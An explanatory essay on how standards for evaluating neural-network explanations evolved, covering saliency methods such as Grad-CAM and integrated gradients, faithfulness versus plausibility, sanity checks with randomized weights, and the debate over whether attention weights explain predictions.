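# How standards for judging explanations of neural networks changed, from saliency maps to mechanistic interpretability

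## What it means to test an explanation of a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process. The people who build one can print out every number in it and still not know why it labelled a photograph "dog". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to study the inner workings of networks back to the 1980s. These attempts multiplied once large networks began to work well on images in the early 2010s. Since then researchers have produced heatmaps drawn over pictures, written descriptions of single components, and diagrams of the parts that carry out a task. They have also changed their minds more than once about what evidence such explanations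 need.

### Networks as layers of numbers

A network receives its input as numbers, which for a photograph are the brightness values of the pixels. The numbers pass through a series of layers made of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. In a worked example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, three inputs and three weights give a neuron a sum of −2.0. The activation function in the example maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the neuron passes about 0.12 to the next layer. This output is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

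The last layer of a network that classifies images produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any fixed total, so a final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the logits for dog, wolf and cat are 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Interpretability experiments often track a logit instead of the final answer because a logit can change a lot before the answer changes.

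Training sets the weights. The network processes a batch of labelled examples, a formula measures how far its predictions are from the labels, and an algorithm calculates the gradient, the rate at which that error would change as each weight changes. Training repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The same method can calculate gradients for the input. The gradient of the dog logit with respect to one pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel gets brighter. If the gradient is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. Some of the early heatmaps coloured pixels based on these gradients.

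Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of them predict the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. In each layer, attention first mixes information across tokens, and a block of ordinary neurons then transforms each token's list separately (Ladner and Althoff, 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*). Several attention heads do the mixing in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, and brings over information in proportion to those weights. When processing "she" in "Anna thanked Ben because she", a head might put most of its weight on "Anna".

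Both steps add their output to the running list of numbers without overwriting it. The list at any layer is therefore the starting list plus everything the heads and neurons have added since, so a researcher can measure or remove one head's contribution.

### Two things to explain

Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "dog" may want to know which parts of the photograph mattered. The usual answer is a saliency map, which colours each part of an input by its estimated importance to the model's output. For text, the map colours words.

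The person may instead want to know which parts of the network produced the output. The explanation then identifies a neuron, a feature or a circuit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in one neuron or in a direction across many. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" for this kind of study in 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to doubt.

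Which pixels a network depends on and how it combines them are separate questions. Two networks may both depend on the dog's ears in a photograph but combine the pixels in quite different ways, and a saliency map will not show the difference. Researchers can test a claim about pixels by changing the photograph, but to test a claim about an attention head, they have to change something inside the network.

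### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn by relying on the grass, because nearly all the dogs in its training pictures stood on grass. If a saliency map highlights the dog, most people would find the map convincing. It is plausible but not faithful, because it doesn't show what the network relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to standardize the terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They criticized many earlier papers for confusing the two or not saying which one they were measuring. In their example of the harm this can cause, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation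 to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to question it.

The lawn example has four possible outcomes:

| | Map lights up the dog | Map lights up the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Network relied on the dog | Faithful and plausible | Neither |
| Network relied on the grass | Plausible but unfaithful | Faithful but implausible |

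A person looking at the map can tell which column applies but not which row. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes the same four cases for a photograph of a bird. It marks only one of them, a sound model with a faithful map, as a case where judging by looks leads to the right conclusion. In the bottom right cell, which is easy to overlook, the map has exposed a real fault in the network, but a viewer may reject it as a bad map. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) raises the more general possibility that a method might describe a model's inner processes well and people might still discard the result as nonsense.

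Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so on some inputs it will depart from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued that repeatedly searching for counterexamples was unproductive, and asked for measures of how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or inputs. Researchers studying circuits later used the word in a narrower sense that they could compute. They called a circuit faithful to the extent that it reproduces the full model's behaviour when run without the rest of the network. A circuit can meet this standard and still compute its outputs differently from the full model.

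### The missing answer key

A network's predictions on test photographs are easy to check against the photographs' labels, but there is no corresponding list of correct explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a short history of the field, draws this contrast. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that uncovering the true mechanism is arguably what interpretability methods are for, which means that researchers who already knew the mechanism would not need the methods.

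Human annotations don't help test whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, people who could judge that would already understand the model. An annotator can outline the dog in a photo, but the outline records where the dog is, or what the network ought to have used. A method may score well against such outlines just by locating the dog, even if the network relied on something else.

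An interpretability researcher with access to a network can read and change every weight and activation, whereas neuroscientists can record only a fraction of a brain's activity. But the researcher still lacks a short, correct description of what the weights and activations do together, and there may be more than one. For example, a researcher might describe the same attention head as a part that copies the previous token or as a particular multiplication of matrices. A more serious problem is that two contradictory accounts may both fit every measurement so far. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence can single out one explanation. Barez and colleagues still list as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

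### What researchers test instead

Researchers have no answer key to check explanations against, so they have relied mainly on six substitutes. These became prominent roughly in the order given here, with a lot of overlap.

Judging by appearance means looking at an explanation and deciding whether it makes sense. Dembinsky and colleagues found that many studies still relied on the notion that "You'll know it when you see it". Judging this way measures only plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

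A null baseline is the same method run on a system known to lack what the researcher is looking for, such as a network with random weights. If the heatmap for an untrained network outlines the dog as neatly as the heatmap for the trained one, the outline must come from the photograph or the method, since the untrained network has learned nothing about dogs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning experiment on a dead fish, recommends this comparison for every kind of interpretability method. An explanation that differs between the trained and random networks depends on something the network gained in training, but it may still describe it wrongly. A network with random weights also passes on a scrambled version of its input, so its activations still carry some information about the dog. A researcher with a narrower question may prefer to randomise a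 single block of layers or stop training partway.

In an intervention, a researcher changes part of the input or the network and records what happens to the output. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Google's glossary defines ablation as removing a component and then retraining the model without it. Interpretability researchers skip the retraining because they want to know how the existing network uses the component, and a retrained network could learn to compensate for its absence. To ablate a neuron, a researcher can set its activation to zero. But if the activation is normally near 5, zero may be a value that the later layers have never received, and the output may get worse for that reason alone. Setting the activation to its average over many inputs keeps it at its usual level and removes only the information specific to the current input.

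A researcher can test a proposed circuit by ablating either the circuit or everything outside it. Suppose a network answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, but only 20% after the researcher ablates the circuit. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of the two figures, here 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. If the circuit alone still answers 72% correctly when everything else is ablated, its sufficiency score is 72/80, or 0.9. Removing almost any large piece of a network does some damage, so neither score means much without a comparison, and they advise repeating both tests on randomly chosen components of the same total size. Activation patching is a gentler intervention that copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another.

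One test of an explanation is whether a person or program that has it can predict what the model, or one part of it, will do on new inputs. In forward simulation, a version of this test, people see an input and the explanation and guess the model's decision without access to the model. The fair comparison is with people who guess from the input alone.

Researchers can also test an explanation method by building or training a model whose mechanism they know in advance and checking whether the method recovers it. They may set a small network's weights by hand, or insert a few words into the training data so that those words go with a particular label, and then check whether the method ranks them highest. A method that succeeds on such a model may still fail on one that nobody designed.

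One test of an explanation is whether it helps someone do a job, such as finding the cause of a model's error, better than they could without it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued for this standard in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using measurable tasks as proxies for safety goals that are harder to test directly. Jacovi and Goldberg had already raised an objection in 2020, using a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. The system highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect how the model reached its answers.

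## 2013 to 2017: heatmaps judged by eye

Researchers devised most of the best-known saliency methods between 2013 and 2017, and usually judged the resulting maps by eye. They mostly wanted to explain convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition at the time. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each position matches each filter. Each filter produces a grid of activations that keeps the rough layout of the image. Most of these networks used the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

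### How the methods work

The most direct way to find out which parts of an image matter to a classifier is to cover them and record how its output changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The method is slow because each covered patch needs its own run of the network.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, got a whole map from one backward pass. They started from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it in the neighbourhood of any one image. The weights of that function are the gradient of the class logit S with respect to the pixels. A colour pixel has three values, so they ignored the signs and took the largest of the three:

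M(i, j) = max over colours c of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)|

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, made cleaner pictures with guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass at each ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input and g the gradient arriving from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes g on if z is positive. Deconvolution, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, passes it on if g is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both and otherwise passes on zero, which removes the contribution of any neuron that pushes the score down. The result is no longer the gradient of the score, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged.

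Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Write Aᵏ for the activation grid of filter k. The method averages the gradient of the class logit over all positions in the grid to get one weight αₖ per filter, then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative totals:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

On the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, this gives a 14 × 14 grid, which they enlarged to the size of the photograph. To recover fine detail, they multiplied the enlarged grid by the guided backpropagation map and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

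Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compared the input x with a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from one to the other:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output and i is the index of one pixel value. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

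SmoothGrad came from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*. They suspected that gradient maps look speckled because the gradient jumps about between images that a person could not tell apart. So they added random noise to the image n times, computed a gradient map M for each noisy copy, and averaged:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

They saw little further change in the pictures beyond 50 copies.

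### One input, several answers

Sundararajan and colleagues used a network with a single input and a single ReLU to show how two methods can disagree:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a function's output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and a gradient map would give this input no importance. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

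The table extends the same calculation to the other pixel-level methods and to a second input, x = 0.5. For SmoothGrad, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Guided backpropagation gives 0 everywhere, even where the output is rising, because the gradient reaching the ReLU from above is always −1 and the method discards negative gradients.

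At x = 2, the gradient is 0 and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1. Both are correct, because the gradient measures whether a small change to x would alter the output, while integrated gradients measures how much of the output is due to x being 2 instead of 0. With a baseline of 1.5, where the output is already 1, integrated gradients also gives 0. A viewer comparing the first two results as heatmaps would see a dark pixel in one and a bright pixel in the other, and could not tell from the pictures which map suited their purpose.

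### What counted as evidence

Smilkov and colleagues wrote that "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation of sensitivity maps", their term for saliency maps. They said they would follow earlier work in using two kinds of qualitative evaluation. The work they cited included the papers that introduced gradient maps, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" (2017) used two criteria to judge saliency maps. The first was visual coherence, which means that the highlights fall on the object of interest rather than the background. The paper reports that, in a random sample of 200 images inspected by eye, SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on pictures with a uniform background. The second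 criterion was discriminativity, which means that if a photograph contains a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon.

Visual coherence tests plausibility, and a faithful map of the network that relied on the grass would fail the test. Smilkov and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they allowed that the scattered pixels in a speckled map might be central to the network's decision. Discriminativity is a somewhat better test, because a map that looks the same for every class can't explain why one class scored higher than another.

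When people judged heatmaps by eye, the way a map was displayed could also affect their verdict. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and that without a cap on these values the map may be almost entirely black. Some methods, including integrated gradients with a black baseline, multiply the gradients by the pixel values. This makes maps look crisper, but some of the crispness may come from edges in the photograph. Multiplying also gives every black pixel a score of zero, so the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball.

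The other papers relied on pictures too. Springenberg and colleagues offered sharper, cleaner images as the evidence for guided backpropagation. Sundararajan and colleagues placed their maps beside gradient maps and judged that theirs better reflected the distinctive features of each image. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) overstates the pattern when it concludes that none of these methods had been evaluated quantitatively when they were introduced, since there were several exceptions.

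### Exceptions

Object localization was the earliest numerical test. Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to draw boxes around objects and entered the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. With five guesses allowed per image, their method failed on 46.4% of test images. The winning method failed on 29.9%, but it had training data showing where the objects were, which theirs did not. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar test on a different network with one guess per image, and Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps. These error rates are objective, but finding the object is not evidence that a heatmap faithfully shows how the network made its decision.

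Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with online workers. In the first, 43 people saw a map made for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph and had to say which kind it was for. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation; guessing would give about 50%. In the second, 54 people compared maps from two networks that had both labelled an image correctly, and rated which seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. They favoured the network with the higher overall accuracy, by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

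Neither study tested faithfulness, so Selvaraju and colleagues separately compared the explanations with maps made by covering patches of the image. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order the regions identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM scored higher than guided backpropagation (0.254 versus 0.168), but both correlations were low.

The same paper contains a more persuasive case, because the maps led to a prediction that someone could check. A network trained to tell doctors from nurses was only 82% accurate on new images, and Grad-CAM maps suggested that it was looking at faces and hairstyles. The training pictures turned out to be skewed, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. After Selvaraju and colleagues balanced the training set, accuracy rose to 90%, though balancing the data might have helped whatever the maps had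 shown.

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues believed they were the first to ask how to evaluate heatmaps objectively. Their test replaces 9 × 9 blocks of pixels with random values, starting with the block that the map ranks highest, and averages the fall in the class score over the first 100 replacements. A faithful map should make the score fall quickly. As a baseline, they replaced blocks in random order, and gradient maps did worse than this baseline on SUN397, one of three sets of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which co-author Sebastian Bach had helped to develop, got the best results. It distributes the output score backwards among the neurons.

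Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score could fall just because scrambled images look unlike the training images. They could think of no empirical test that separated the faults of an explanation method from those of the model or the effects of altering the image. So they listed properties that any method should have and looked for a method that had them. One was that if changing a single input changes the output, that input must get some credit. The gradient breaks this rule in the example above. Another was that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Integrated gradients meets both requirements, and its attributions always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline.

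Axioms can rule out an explanation method without anyone inspecting its heatmaps, but someone still has to choose the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only method that adds up gradients along a single path and always treats interchangeable inputs alike. If averages over several paths are allowed, other methods also qualify. For example, when a function returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley-Shubik, an older method from economics, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring either answer seemed "somewhat subjective".

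### First calls for explicit standards

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that researchers were claiming interpretability without defining it. Some meant transparency, or understanding how the model works. Others meant explanations produced after the fact, such as saliency maps, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism. Lipton asked anyone claiming interpretability to define it specifically, and anyone offering after-the-fact explanations to also state an objective and show evidence that the explanations meet it.

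He was especially wary of saliency maps, because they describe the model only near one input, and changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. He also warned that researchers who tune explanations to satisfy people could, deliberately or not, end up with plausible but misleading ones. Jacovi and Goldberg made much the same distinction between plausibility and faithfulness four years later.

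Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that most evaluation relied on recognising a good explanation on sight. They thought this reasonable as a first check, but it gave no way to compare methods or to know when a result would carry over to a new task. They proposed three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real job with the explanations, for example doctors diagnosing patients. The standard of comparison is how much explanations written by people help.
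- **Human-grounded:** ordinary people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an explanation.
- **Functionally grounded:** a formal measure stands in for people. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate once human experiments had validated the kind of model being measured.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule was that the evaluation should match the claim. If a paper claims that its explanations help doctors, it should test them with doctors, or at least with people doing a similar task. Under this scheme, the Grad-CAM studies with online workers were human-grounded and the block-replacement test was functionally grounded, though nobody had first checked that people could use the explanations that scored high on it. The scheme is mainly about whether explanations work for people, not whether they are faithful. The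 task that comes closest to testing faithfulness is predicting the model's output, because people had to predict it even when it was wrong.

The proposal did not change practice immediately. Been Kim also co-wrote *SmoothGrad*, which appeared four months later and judged its maps by eye. In 2018 Kim co-wrote, with Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which tested whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized.

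## 2017 to 2020: tests that heatmaps and attention weights failed

### Randomizing the network

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a saliency map can't help anyone find faults in a network if the map looks the same when the network has learned nothing. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and in another they trained networks on scrambled labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran its tests mainly on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In cascading randomization, the researchers randomized the weights nearest the output and recomputed the maps, then randomized the next block down as well, continuing until no trained weights remained after 17 steps. They also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights everywhere else, to see which layers a map depended on. They repeated both procedures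 on small networks that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can only do this by memorizing its training images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers gave the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations look the same as those from a network trained on the real diagnoses, neither set explains the connection between scan and diagnosis.

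They compared maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, one using signed scores, so that pixels counting against the class ranked lowest, and the other using only the size of each score. The third compared the structure of the two maps in small windows, and the fourth compared the directions of their edges. To find out how unrelated maps would score, they compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

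Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers had their weights randomized. On an X-ray of a child's bones, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate age and for the same network with random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation, had helped online workers the most in 2016.

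Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On the structural measure, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. Adebayo and colleagues judged each method from the pictures and plotted curves, and didn't set a numerical threshold for passing.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those of guided backpropagation and its variants. A small calculation suggests why. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter followed by ReLUs and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel are active. In a uniform patch of sky, this pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the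 same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

### Why integrated gradients gave a split result

The integrated gradients map for an image of a bird still showed the bird's outline after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The map's rank correlation with the original also stayed high when pixels were ranked by absolute value. When the ranking kept positive and negative signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began.

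Both results follow from multiplying the gradients by the pixel values, as integrated gradients does with a black baseline. Suppose the strokes of a digit have the value 1 and the background 0. Every background pixel scores 0 whatever the gradients are. A stroke pixel might score +0.4 in the trained network and −0.5 in the random one. The two maps agree on which pixels have large scores, so the digit is visible in both, but they agree only by chance on whether a pixel counts for or against the label. Gupta and Arora (2019) make the more general point in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* that if you multiply an image by two unrelated random vectors, both products look like the image.

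One proposed fix computes a map for every possible label and keeps a pixel only if the chosen label gives it a higher positive score, or a lower negative score, than any other label does. In a random network with 1,000 labels, the chosen label will rarely have the most extreme score for a pixel, so the map goes almost blank and the method passes the randomization test. As with any null baseline, passing doesn't show that the method is faithful.

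### An objection about the choice of images

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the tests could also fail a method unfairly. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network preserves the digit's outline, its saliency map will show the digit. A trained network should also rely on the digit, so the two maps may match even if the saliency method works properly. Many ImageNet photographs have a single centred object and could cause the same problem.

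They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would not highlight everything in the image. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both pictures for a random one.

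These results show that guided backpropagation does depend on the network's weights in some settings, so "independent of the model" was too strong a conclusion. But Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and relied on example maps judged by eye. For ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation could still produce an equally convincing map from an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that a useful map must depend on the model. They mainly objected that the test was too weak to choose between methods, since both passed once the task was suitable.

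### Changing the input

Other researchers left the network's predictions alone and changed its input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every image and corrected for it in the first layer. If a neuron there computes wᵀx + b, subtracting wᵀm from its constant b cancels the shift:

wᵀ(x + m) + (b − wᵀm) = wᵀx + b

Kindermans and colleagues compared two versions of a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons that read MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0. The two versions had identical weights, activations after the first step and predictions, so the researchers argued that their saliency maps should be identical too.

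Gradients and guided backpropagation passed. Multiplying the gradient by the input failed, because a pixel with value 0.8 and gradient 2 scores 1.6 before the shift and −0.4 after it. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zero but passed with a black image as the baseline, because black shifted along with the other pixel values. When Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard as the shift, the black baseline failed too. They also worked out which shift would make the map for a digit look like a hand-drawn cat. The cat still appeared in the maps when they limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible.

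Integrated gradients would have passed every version of this test if its baseline had received the same shift as the image, because the difference between them would not have changed. Its failure therefore comes mainly from the choice of baseline, which users have to make without knowing the right answer. The results for guided backpropagation also show why one test is not enough. It passed this test because the shift does not affect its output, but failed another a year later because its output hardly depended on the weights.

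Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and searched for tiny changes to a photograph that would alter its heatmap but not its predicted label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, and tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. One kind of attack took up to 300 small steps, each lowering the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest. Another moved the centre of the heatmap as far as possible. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck after the heatmap had moved to a cloud above it.

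The baseline test randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, on what is normally a scale of 0 to 255. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed the same. The maps mostly kept their overall shape, however, so they looked less changed than that figure suggests. The deliberate attacks changed the maps much more. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

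Ghorbani and colleagues noted that a gradient map may be correct both before and after the change, since it measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. When the two maps differ, it is because the network's own gradient changes rapidly between nearly identical images. The result therefore doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful, but it is a reason not to treat one map as an explanation of how a network handles similar images, for example when a doctor uses it to decide where to take a biopsy.

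### Scores that disagreed with each other

Researchers also used numerical scores to compare saliency methods. The best-known scores followed the 2015 block-replacement test and measured how far the network's confidence fell when the pixels a map ranked highest were replaced. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether such scores were consistent. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images.

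Small changes to the test changed how the methods ranked. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, the gradient multiplied by the input came first. When they used random colours instead, SHAP, a method that divides credit among the pixels, came first. They also tried replacing the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should make confidence fall slowly if the map is good. In that test, the gradient multiplied by the input came last, and the edge detector was among the best.

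The edge detector did well because it gives low scores to large patches of uniform colour, and replacing those patches with an average colour removes little that the network needs. When the highest-scoring pixels are replaced first, giving every pixel along an edge the same average colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove the edge. The test scores therefore partly measured how the replacement colour interacted with the picture.

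Rankings also varied from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. They studied one network and one dataset, and claimed only that the results prove such scores can be unreliable. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain tests, which train a new network on the altered images so that the images are no longer unfamiliar to it. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent blurriness bias in the scores from these tests.

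### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seemed to explain a network's output without any of these methods, because the network computes the weights itself. In many language networks of the time, a recurrent layer read a text word by word and produced a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. Attention gave the words weights that added up to 1, and the output depended on the weighted average of the hidden states. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and suggested that the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction.

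*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two properties that attention weights should have if they explain a model's predictions. One was agreement with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace computed the rank correlation of the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On IMDb film reviews, the average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. A simpler network that processed each word separately reached about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layer caused the low correlations, since its hidden state for one word also carries information about the words around it.

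They also expected different attention weights to lead to different predictions. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction. This can happen if the recurrent layer has spread the negative verdict across all the hidden states, because any weighted average of them will then be negative.

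Exceptions included cases where a network correctly found evidence of diabetes in hospital notes. A few words usually indicated the disease, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients were not a ground truth and that unimportant words could add noise to the correlations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the attention weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for every text, without showing that any one network would produce all the alternatives. The search was also loosely constrained, because it could reweight an average of 179 words in a film review and had to preserve only one number. And an alternative explanation doesn't make the original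 false if attention offers one of several possible explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first trained networks with equal attention weights for every word and measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On one set of news articles the score barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped that dataset and a similar one, because attention weights are a poor test case when a network doesn't need attention. Next, they trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights varied from that alone. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.

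For the third test, they gave attention weights to a simple network that saw each word without its context. For the fourth, they trained a complete network, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores with four sets of weights, including the adversary's. The sentences also come from film reviews.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences | IMDb reviews |
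|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that the original network relied on those words, because weights can help a second network without describing how the first one worked.

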